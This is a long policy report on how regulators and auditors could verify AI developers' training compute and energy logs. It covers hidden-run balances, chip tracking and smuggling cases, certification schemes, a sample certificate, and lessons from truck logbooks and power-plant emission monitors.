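With 16-bit training, an inspector would clear the site if they assumed 40% utilisation but not if they assumed 60%, and the conclusion changes at about 53%. A developer hiding a run won't volunteer its utilisation, so the inspector should assume the highest believable figure. At 60%, the unexplained hours would have to fall below 4.6 million to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits, and below 2.3 million at 8 bits.

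Mistakes in the explained hours matter just as much. If 10% of the "other verified work" was really training, the hours available for a hidden run would rise to 10.8 million, enough for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP even at 40% utilisation and 16 bits. Idle time is easier to check because idle accelerators draw less power. At the rates used earlier, 10 million idle hours would use 3 GWh, while 10 million hours of training would use 10 GWh. Rack meters could also show whether the accelerators were working during the 5.2 million unexplained hours.

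Scher and Thiergart suggest making some accelerators unusable for a large training run. A data centre could connect accelerators in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that accelerators exchange during training. Even at 60% utilisation, one group could perform only about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 16 bits. An inspector could then leave those groups out of the balance without seeing the developer's code, though someone would have to make sure nobody rewired them.

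A clean balance for one site doesn't rule out a missing run, because the developer could have used other sites too. At 40% utilisation and 16 bits, two sites with 5.2 million unexplained hours each would both pass, but together they could supply 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart expect that sites with as few as 5,000 accelerators could share a large run. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across sites, and across years in case a run starts in one year and ends in the next. To do this, they would need to know where all the sites are.

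### Registers of large clusters

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, starting with companies' own announcements. Meta, for example, has announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. Their combined peak speed is about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second, more than three times the speed at which President Biden's 2023 order would have required a report.

No later federal measure has restored those reports, and two export rules that might have produced a partial list of foreign clusters also failed. The first capped the number of chips for most countries but allowed more to companies that accepted strict security and reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department abandoned that rule in 2025, and in March 2026 it withdrew a later draft that tied export licences to the planned size of the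 cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

The EU's energy database is the closest thing to a register currently in force. A site with only about 390 of the example run's accelerators would reach the 500 kW reporting threshold at the servers' rated power. The database would give the Commission a list of European sites to ask about, though it does not count accelerators.

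### Customers of cloud companies

A register of owners would miss developers that rent accelerators. Erben and colleagues describe a scheme in which cloud companies identify their large customers, including who ultimately owns them and what they want the computing for. Banks already check their customers' identity and ownership to prevent money laundering. Without the ownership check, a developer could rent 2,500 accelerators through each of four subsidiaries and appear to the cloud company as four unrelated customers.

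President Biden's order called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers who used computing power on the scale of the most advanced models. President Trump revoked the order, which ended the reporting plan. In the EU, customer identification for this purpose is still only a proposal.

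In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a new rule restricting data centres outside the United States from giving China and some other countries remote access to advanced chips (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). A data centre can hardly comply without identifying its customers. But the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent the same chips.

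Rogelberg also cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that the Chinese company ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. That range spans a factor of 20 even though specialists were studying a well-known customer, so public information is unlikely to expose an obscure one.

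Two bills in Congress would go further:

- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. The House passed it in January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and it was still moving through Congress in late July, when another firm published Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).
- The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, as IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) explains. That would help with customers a cloud company already suspects, but it would not give the authorities a full list.

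### Chip sales records

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced accelerators. If sales records showed that a developer had bought 30,000 accelerators and its declared sites held 20,000, the inspector would know to ask about the other 10,000. Those could supply another 87.6 million accelerator-hours a year, far more than any error in the balance above.

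American officials have part of this trail. Export filings and licence applications list quantities and buyers, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records add up past shipments and do not show what a site holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres in the Data Center Validated End User pre-approval programme have to keep them and report twice a year. The November rule should add records, since exporters now need licences to send chips to several Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

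Chips are harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia sells partly through server builders and distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Erben and colleagues suggest making chip vendors disclose large transactions, while Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Neither measure exists in American or EU law.

Sellers and buyers can also forge the paperwork. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that the nine include a senior Nvidia manager. A registry would contain any false entries its members made, so someone still has to inspect the chips in person.

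### Physical counts and the replica servers

The Commerce Department already inspects some buyers of American chips. An indictment published in March 2026 alleges that three men tried to defeat such an inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China in unmarked boxes.

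The men allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers at the places where the company was supposedly storing its purchases. The manufacturer's staff did an audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras filmed them doing it.

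Ting-Wei Sun, described in the indictment as a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

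Inspectors can count the right number of boxes and stickers even when the servers are in another country, whatever the courts decide about the remaining defendants. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to switch the equipment on and look for signs of tampering. For stronger proof, inspectors can verify a running chip's identity using its built-in key. Checking a small random sample of chips would be enough to expose widespread fraud, as with re-running segments of training.

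Avellar and Grunewald also propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or other official post. This saves inspectors a journey and leaves the owner little time to bring a chip back from another country. But a genuine chip delivered on time may still have spent the year on an undeclared run. Counting chips establishes the total capacity in the balance, but the inspector still has to account for how the chips' hours were used.

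The Chip Security Act would require regular location checks on exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options, including on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 version calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give owners time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the hair dryer example supports this objection.

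With location signals, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use an unusually fast private line to make a chip appear closer than it is, or take control of the server. The method also does not work while a chip is in a box.

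The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act was not yet law at that point.

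### Electricity, satellites and employees

An undeclared cluster still needs a building and a power supply. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for such clusters with satellite images and electricity data, but only as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud, because this monitoring is intrusive.

The EU's database and the planned American reports from electricity companies could supply some of the electricity data. But the proposed American register of customers above 50 MW would miss the example run's 15 MW site, and splitting the accelerators between two buildings would leave each using less than 8 MW. Scher and Thiergart expect covert data centres to be hard to find. An image may show a new substation and cooling equipment, but a data centre running a chatbot service needs those too.

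Employees can tell inspectors what the computing was for, which meters and images can't show. An engineer who knows that 1,000 accelerators were used throughout July to train an undeclared model can tell an inspector which hours to examine. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and they can report through the AI Office's confidential channel. Erben and colleagues would include staff of cloud companies among potential whistleblowers, since they may notice a large job that the developer never declared. An authority can't count on anyone coming forward, though, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that the logs are complete.

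### Sites outside the authority's reach

The EU's difficulty in obtaining cloud records applies to undeclared runs too, because about three-quarters of data centres and most companies that sell accelerators are outside Europe. The Commission cannot, for example, send inspectors to Texas or make a local cloud company identify its customers. An engineer there would also depend mainly on American law for protection against dismissal. A Texas developer that kept its model entirely out of Europe would have nothing to declare under the AI Act.

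American export law reaches further because it still applies to chips after they leave the country. A foreign reseller can be liable for passing them to a forbidden buyer, although Avellar and Grunewald note that checking the reseller's records may require help from its government. The weak point is chips that never leave the United States, since they produce no export filings.

Heim and colleagues argue that unless many countries adopt similar rules for cloud companies, developers could move their training to wherever oversight is weakest. Until then, what an inspector can find out about a site depends largely on where it is. If the site in the yearly balance were in Texas, a European official would have to rely on the developer's figure of 10,000 accelerators, and an American official would have no export filing to check it against.

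## Setting up a certification scheme

Few people will see the invoices, meter readings and serial numbers behind a training log. Certification lets everyone else rely on the conclusions of an auditor who has seen them. How much they learn depends on exactly what the auditor certified.

### Certificates for a figure, a process or a product

The developer of the example run could obtain three certificates that would look much the same on its website. The first would confirm that run 17 took 14.4 million accelerator-hours, the second that the company keeps sound records, and the third that the finished model earns grade B for energy efficiency. Only the first establishes a fact about the run, because a company with good procedures can still get a total wrong, and a model that is efficient to use may have been wasteful to train.

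The table sorts four existing schemes. Three are standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The fourth is AI Energy Score, a project that rates finished models from one to five stars.

| Scheme | Kind | What it requires | Fact it would establish about run 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | A system for managing AI, with policies, risk and impact assessments and internal audits | None |
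| ISO 50001 | Process | A system for managing energy, with a baseline, planned measurements and continual improvement | None |
| ISO 14064-3 | Figure | Independent verification of a statement of greenhouse gas emissions | Its emissions, if the statement covers the run separately |
| AI Energy Score | Product | A test of the finished model's electricity use | None |

ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on documenting the computing resources behind an AI system, but a company can omit it if it justifies doing so. Auditors then check whether the company follows its own procedures. If those procedures cover accelerator-hours but not electricity, the company could be certified without ever measuring its electricity use.

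A process certificate can also lend credibility to figures it does not cover. Salesforce's *Measuring AI's Environmental Impact* announces energy and emissions estimates for several of the company's models, including their training, and refers to its "ISO 42001-certified governance standards", but mentions no outside check of the estimates. Salesforce says it used AI Energy Score's method, which it helped to develop. That project rates only the use of finished models, so the training estimates must rest on some extension of the method.

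ISO 50001 is more useful to an auditor because a certified site should have a plan for what it meters and how. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists it among the frameworks that could already guide companies' reports on energy. Many European sites will need an energy management system anyway. Data centres must have one if they average more than 85 terajoules (23.6 GWh) a year, according to the law firm White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*. A building whose only work in a year was the example run would use 16.1 GWh, which is below that threshold. But ISO 50001 lets each organisation set its own targets, and an auditor can confirm that a building is becoming more efficient without knowing what any customer trained there.

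ISO 14064-3 is the closest match for verifying a training log. The verifier and the client agree on the scope and on how large an error would matter, which auditors call materiality. The verifier then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on the reported emissions. Most of these emissions statements cover a whole company for a year, so an omitted run can go unnoticed. If a company emits a million tonnes and treats errors below 5% as immaterial, its total can be off by nearly 50,000 tonnes and still pass. The example run would emit 5,600 tonnes in Germany, so the company could leave it out. A separate statement for the run would prevent this, but it would cover only emissions and the electricity behind them, not the number of operations.

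### What the AI Energy Score measures

To earn a star rating, a model answers 1,000 queries ten times on Nvidia H100 chips, and its score is the chips' average electricity use. Developers of closed models can run the test themselves and upload the log files and a statement that the results are accurate. The project measures the chips' electricity use with CodeCarbon and nvidia-smi, which underreported power in tests by Kocher and colleagues.

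AI Energy Score's star ratings compare models with each other, but it describes the calculation in two ways that give different results. One divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, and the other gives five stars to the most efficient fifth of models. The lowest figure on its leaderboard is 1.31 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, and in one class of models the highest energy use is 62 times the lowest. If the lowest figure in that class is 1.31 watt-hours, equal bands would give five stars to any model using up to about 17 watt-hours, which is about 13 times as much as the most efficient model uses.

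None of this depends on training. A developer can often make a model use less energy in operation by building it smaller and training it for longer, so a model with a better grade may have taken more energy to train. AI Energy Score describes training energy as well understood but hard to verify, because outsiders often have to trust the developer's data.

Readers can also mistake a listing for an endorsement. OECD's *AI Energy Score* is an entry in a public catalogue of AI tools, with a disclaimer that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools.

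### Who writes the rules and who checks the auditors

A new scheme for training runs would first need a standard. The standard could take its rules for counting operations from the European Commission's guidelines and its rules for counting electricity from ETSI's. It would have to add rules on evidence, such as which records the auditor must see.

The AI Act also provides for European standards on energy. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Commission's requests to the standards bodies cover the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The Green Software Foundation notes that the Commission has until August 2028 to report on progress. A European technical report, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, offers a framework for quantifying AI's environmental impact. Technical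 reports don't set requirements, so nobody can certify a company against one.

An accreditation body then decides which auditors are competent to issue certificates. Each EU country has a national body for this. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO 14065 does the same for those that verify environmental statements. Neither standard was designed for counting training operations. An emissions specialist who understands electricity meters may still miss that a developer used a chip's 8-bit peak speed to calculate the operations in a 16-bit training run. A computer engineer would probably notice that error but might not check who can edit the invoices.

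Audit teams will therefore need both kinds of expertise. An accreditation body could test applicants by giving them a log with planted errors and seeing which ones they find. It should also bar anyone who built a developer's logging system, or who sells the developer computing time, from certifying that developer. Cloud companies can still supply excellent evidence for the audit.

### What the auditor samples

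Entries in a training log vary widely in size. If 999 of 1,000 entries are short tests and one is the main run, an auditor who picks 20 entries at random has only a 2% chance of checking the main run. Financial auditors solve this problem by sampling units of money instead of invoices, which makes them more likely to pick large invoices. A training auditor could sample accelerator-hours in the same way.

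The auditor would pick logged accelerator-hours at random, such as accelerator 4,217 between 09:00 and 10:00 on 12 April, and look for each one in the cloud company's billing records and the rack's meter readings. If 5% of the logged hours were false, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% were false, the auditor would need a sample of 299 for the same chance.

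This test finds hours in the log that did not happen, but it can't find hours missing from the log. To find those, the auditor has to draw hours at random from the billing records and look for each one in the log. This second test matters more to a regulator worried that usage is being understated.

The amount of checking determines the level of assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview staff, recalculate the totals and look for implausible ratios, such as 1.9 kW per accelerator. The auditor then states that they found nothing to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also visit the site, trace samples to outside records and test the controls on the log. They would then state that the figure is correct in all material respects.

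Assurance is separate from the margin of error. A meter may be accurate to within 1%, but an auditor who has not confirmed which racks it measures can have little confidence in the total.

### Renewal, suspension and liability

Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. A certificate for a finished run needs no renewal, but the auditor has to start before the run begins to have time to inspect the meters, count the chips and arrange to receive the log's daily hashes. An auditor hired in August to certify the example run would arrive after the 10,000 accelerators had been reassigned to other work.

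Product grades can go out of date even if the product stays the same. AI Energy Score recalculates its stars about every six months without retesting old models, so a model can lose a star because better ones have come out. Its labels carry a date for this reason.

If a company refuses its yearly audit or leaves a serious fault uncorrected, the certifier can suspend a process certificate, usually for up to six months, and then withdraw it. Suspension makes less sense for a certificate that covers the figure for a single training run, because the company cannot improve a finished run. If the figure is wrong, the certifier should withdraw the certificate and issue a corrected one. A public register would need to show the current status of every certificate, because the certifier cannot recall copies that customers have already downloaded.

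The developer remains responsible for its own figures. Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine a provider for supplying incorrect information even if an auditor had missed the error. The certifier is normally liable to the developer under their contract, often up to a fixed limit. An investor or customer who relied on the certificate has no contract with the certifier and may find it hard to claim damages, depending on national law.

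Buyers can protect themselves by writing the figures into their contracts. AI Energy Score offers a sample clause under which a buyer may treat a material deviation from the disclosed score as a breach. A similar clause could cover training electricity. The buyer could then bring a claim against the developer without proving that the auditor was careless.

### The Commission's study and the possible label

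The European Commission has been looking for a common way to measure AI's energy use since at least 2024. That November, Kilian Gross of the AI Office said that once a method existed, the Commission could put it in a delegated act (Kroet, 2024, *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*). A colleague, Irina Orssich, said that during the negotiations on the AI Act, "it was hardly possible to measure it." The Commission also sought a contractor that year to study how to measure and encourage energy-efficient AI.

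As part of that study, the Commission opened a consultation in April 2026 that ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The Commission asked companies of all sizes, including suppliers of components and services, what data they could obtain. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) lists the data of interest, including operations, number formats, power draw, hardware, location and data-centre overheads. The log for the example run already contains most of these. The AI Office planned to publish only a summary of aggregated answers, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, so outsiders will not see which companies said they could supply which data.

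The study is also meant to help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. The legal basis for a label is doubtful, as MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks one under the AI Act. The Act lets the Commission set measurement methods for documentation that goes to the authorities, which is very different from making companies display a grade to the public. The label for data centres is based on a different law, the Energy Efficiency Directive. For AI models, the Commission could propose new legislation or offer a voluntary label, but companies with poor grades would have little reason to volunteer.

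A label would also need a rule for combining the energy used in training with the energy used to answer requests. If the example run's 16.1 GWh were spread over 10 billion requests during the model's lifetime, training would add 1.6 watt-hours to each, nearly seven times Google's figure for a typical Gemini request. With a trillion requests, it would add 0.016 watt-hours, so the grade would depend mostly on a forecast of how many requests the model will answer. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an estimate that use accounts for 60% of AI's energy consumption, and argues that people can hardly choose an efficient model without information about it. A grade for use alone would help them more, with the training total printed separately.

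A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code of Practice seems to excuse providers from the existing duty to document energy use in some circumstances, which is the problem with the "N/A" option on the documentation form. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports the Commission's reply that it could only judge the code as a whole. The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, closed her inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)). Closing this gap should come before any label, because a certificate cannot make up for a missing energy figure.

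### Trade secrets and open data

The main argument for certification is that it can tell the public whether a developer passed an audit without revealing the developer's confidential information. *Reducing AI's Carbon Footprint* (Schaeffer, 2025) makes this argument for a voluntary American "green" label modeled on organic food certification, in which producers submit reports and allow inspections in return for a label that helps them sell their products.

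Schaeffer considers an alternative, making technology companies share their training data with one another, which he expects would save duplicated work and cut emissions faster. He rejects it for now because of privacy, resistance from companies and the risk that courts would rule that an agency had exceeded its powers. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not settle whether companies should publish their energy figures, because a competitor would learn far less from a figure such as "16.1 GWh" than from the dataset.

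Schaeffer acknowledges that a label could turn into greenwashing, with companies advertising environmental benefits they have not delivered. His proposed criteria increase that risk because a company could claim to meet them without measuring a total. They cover efficient algorithms, hardware and data centres, and restraint in scaling up. The label would have to include a measured figure to establish anything about a training run.

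*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) instead calls on the leading developers to routinely publish energy figures that others can verify. The paper is about using models, but its argument also applies to training. Outsiders found the unexplained hours in Llama 3.1's training and the possible missing processor in Noor's because the developers had published their numbers. Nobody could have repeated the calculation if the developers had published only a grade.

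Whether a verdict is enough depends on the purpose. A treaty inspector may need only a trustworthy statement that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP. A researcher estimating a country's electricity demand needs kilowatt-hours, because letter grades can't be added up. The public won't be able to check a published total against the invoices, so the best arrangement for energy is to publish the total and have an auditor certify it.

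The number of operations is more sensitive. Anyone who knows the example run's total and the size of its model can use the architecture formula to calculate how many tokens the developer trained it on. A certificate could give the public a range, such as "between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP", and give the regulator the exact figure. The auditor would still see everything, and may work for the developer's competitors. The scheme should therefore keep detailed records on the developer's premises and bar auditors from moving straight to a competitor's audit.

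### Cost and who pays

This kind of audit has no established market price, but a hypothetical one shows how unevenly the cost could fall. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and an accelerator-hour costs $2. The audit would add about 0.3% to the example run's computing cost of $28.8 million. The small model in *It's All Training* took 16,044 accelerator-hours, including development, so its computing would cost about $32,000 and the audit about three times that.

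A scheme could require reasonable assurance only for runs near or above 10^25 FLOP and accept a cloud invoice with a simple calculation for small ones. Cloud companies could reduce the cost further by having an auditor certify their billing and metering systems once a year. Customers could then rely on that certificate for their computing hours and pay only for checks on the entries they make themselves, such as the purpose of each job.

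In most certification schemes, the company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the company. A regulator could instead collect a levy and assign the auditors. At one cent per accelerator-hour, the levy would be $144,000 for the example run and about $160 for the small project. This levy would be based on the log being audited, so under-reporting would also save the developer money. The regulator could avoid this by basing the levy on cloud invoices or the number of accelerators installed.

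### A certificate for the example run

The certificate below assumes that the developer rented its accelerators and that the auditor started work before the run began. The error margins are invented, but they are based on plausible measurement errors. If the hours are accurate to within 1% and the utilisation is 40%, give or take two percentage points, the number of operations is accurate to within about 5%. If the rack meters are accurate to within 1% and the PUE to within 2.5%, the electricity figure is accurate to within about 3%. Both calculations treat the errors as independent.

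| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Run 17, the pretraining of model M, in data hall 2 from 1 March to 30 April 2026, 00:00 UTC |
| Figures | 14.4 million allocated accelerator-hours; 12.96 million active accelerator-hours; 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP; 16.1 GWh, including cooling and power losses |
| Method | For operations, the hardware formula in the European Commission's guidelines. For electricity, rack meters and the building's PUE for the same two months. |
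| Error margin | Hours 1%, operations 5%, electricity 3%, either way |
| Evidence | We traced 299 accelerator-hours from the log to billing records and meter readings, and another 299 from billing records to the log. |
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the hours and the electricity are correct in all material respects. We treated an error of 5% as material. |
| Limited assurance | We found nothing to suggest a material error in the number of operations. |
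| Exclusions | An abandoned first attempt (2.4 million accelerator-hours), the generation of training data, all later training, equipment outside the metered racks, and the manufacture of hardware |
| Completeness | We did not look for undeclared runs. The number of operations above may be lower than model M's total under the AI Act. |
| Payment and status | The developer paid us a fixed fee. The public register shows whether this certificate is still valid. |

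The operation count receives only limited assurance because the utilisation figure comes from the developer's own software. The auditor could raise the level of assurance by watching the program run for an hour or re-running part of the training. Even at the lower end of the margin of error, the total is about 1.78 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP regardless of what was excluded from the count.

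For a run closer to the threshold, the exclusions could change the result. An exclusion listed only as "earlier experiments" could cover one afternoon on eight chips or ten days on 10,000. A scheme should therefore require auditors to state the size of each exclusion where they know it.

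## How compulsory operating logs have worked in other industries

No government requires AI developers to keep detailed training logs, so nobody knows how well such a rule would work. But truck drivers, power plants and nuclear plants have for decades had to keep operating records, and outsiders have compared some of those records with other evidence.

| Regime | What goes into the log | How | Who checks it |
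|---|---|---|---|
| EU trucks and buses | Distance, speed, the driver's activity, some locations | Tachograph, a sealed recorder | Approved workshops; inspectors at the roadside and at companies |
| US trucks | Driving and rest hours | Electronic device connected to the engine | Roadside inspectors and federal officials |
| US power plants | Hourly pollution | Continuous monitor in the chimney | Testing teams and the Environmental Protection Agency |
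| EU power plants and factories | Yearly greenhouse gas emissions | Fuel meters and laboratory tests, or a continuous monitor | Accredited verifiers and national authorities |
| Nuclear plants | Grams of plutonium and uranium, kilograms of thorium | Weighing, chemical samples and radiation measurements | National authorities and international inspectors |

### Driving hours

American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours in a shift. Companies pay many of them by the mile, which gives them a reason to drive longer than they record. Lockridge (2026), in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, recalls that people often called the old paper logbooks "comic books". The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD mandate affected trucking prices* describes a study suggesting that carriers used to drive more when freight prices were high, and that electronic logs made this harder.

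In Europe, a tachograph records drivers' hours. The rules in force (European Union, 2024) require digital tachographs to store the distance, speed, driver's identity and activity, any faults, and every calibration and repair. The newest models also store the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day, at border crossings, when loading or unloading, and after every three hours of driving.

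A national authority, rather than the manufacturer, certifies each type of tachograph, and approved workshops inspect every unit at least once every two years. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the workshops to check the seals and look for devices that manipulate the readings. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a workshop must replace a broken seal within seven days.

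Inspectors can also query newer tachographs by radio while the vehicle is moving. They receive a short list of warning signs, such as a power cut or a conflict between two measurements of the vehicle's motion. They must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests tampering, and it can never lead to an automatic fine. A training cluster could send a regulator similar signals about a disconnected meter or a changed clock without revealing anything about the model.

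Drivers still break the rules. Offences involving breaks, rest and driving time account for almost half of those found at the roadside, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024). Inspectors did 53% of their checks at the roadside and 47% at company premises, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, which covers 2021 and 2022. They partly target companies with bad records, so the offence figures don't show how common violations are overall.

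The United States made electronic logging devices compulsory in December 2017 but let manufacturers certify their own products. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which keeps the list of approved devices, historically did not test them before listing them.

On 12 November 2026, the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) announced the removal of 133 electronic logging devices (ELDs) from its certified list, the most it had ever removed at once. According to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026), the agency alleged that some suppliers let trucking companies call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods. It alleged that others produced logs in which trucks moved at up to 130 miles per hour, because a faster truck needs less driving time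 to cover the same distance.

Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* describes sworn statements by drivers at a 200-truck company, who said their logging device came with a service that edited their logs on demand. Two other devices that the FMCSA removed had the same owner and address as that supplier. AI developers could also be tempted to have their logs edited, since a company that sells logging software depends on the developers whose hours it records. A register of approved software should therefore list its owners, so that a banned supplier can't return under a new name.

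The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, now wants independent certification like Canada's. It cites an analysis in which fleets caught tampering had a 56% higher crash rate. Tampering may not be the cause, because companies that falsify logs may also neglect safety in other ways.

Trucking companies have 60 days to replace a revoked logging device, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). The same grace period for software that logs training would last as long as the example run, so an auditor would need a second source of data from the start.

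### Whether better driving logs made roads safer

The American mandate was meant to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers. In 2015, the Department of Transportation estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied what happened in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

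The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* describes how researchers studied the mandate's effects. They used eight large carriers as a control group because these had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. They compared this group with smaller carriers, many of which had waited until the devices became compulsory. A change that affected the whole industry, such as bad weather, should appear in both groups.

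After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The researchers think drivers drove more aggressively to cover the same distance once their hours were strictly monitored.

Crashes at small carriers did not fall, though the evidence that they rose is weaker. Heavy Duty Trucking reports increases of 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. An earlier report by Scott's team found no measurable effect on the number of accidents, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019).

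Eight large companies are an imperfect comparison for thousands of small ones. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an analyst who compared the eight months before strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018 with the eight months after, and found "a very dramatic decrease in speeding violations" across the industry. An industry-wide average can fall even while small carriers' violations rise, and he did not dispute the crash findings. According to a government report quoted in FreightWaves' *DOT*, "confounding factors" make it difficult to isolate the mandate's effect on safety.

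The devices made drivers follow the hours rules more closely, especially when the rules were strictly enforced. The most serious violations fell by about 36% shortly after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019). But there is no good evidence that the devices made roads safer.

Training logs could have a similar effect if developers turned to methods that the count misses, such as distillation. A regulator should decide in advance what a log is meant to achieve and measure that as well. If a threshold is meant to identify capable models, the regulator could track the test results of models just below it. If those results kept improving while the models' logged operations stayed the same, the log would be accurate but no longer useful for identifying capable models.

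### Power-plant monitors and missing data

Under the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, power plants must surrender one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Plants can trade allowances, so errors in the readings can cost or save them money. One monitor in the chimney measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide, and another measures the flow of exhaust gas. Multiplying the two readings gives the emissions, much as multiplying accelerator-hours by speed gives the number of operations in a training run.

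J. J. Keller's *Part 75 continuous emission monitoring* explains that the rules also cover how operators install, certify and maintain the monitors. Operators normally check a gas monitor every day against a gas of known concentration. Once or twice a year, a testing team compares the whole system's readings with those from a separate method. If the system reads consistently low, the operator must adjust its readings upwards, but gets no reduction if the system reads high.

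When a plant burns fuel for an hour without a valid reading, the eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* require the operator to record a substitute value. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* make that value higher as the monitor becomes less reliable. The last column below applies the sulphur dioxide rules to utilisation in the example run. It assumes that hourly readings average 40% and peak at 47%, and that the regulator has set a ceiling of 60%.

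| Share of hours with valid readings | Length of gap | Substitute value | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 40% |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 43% |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 40% |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 44% |
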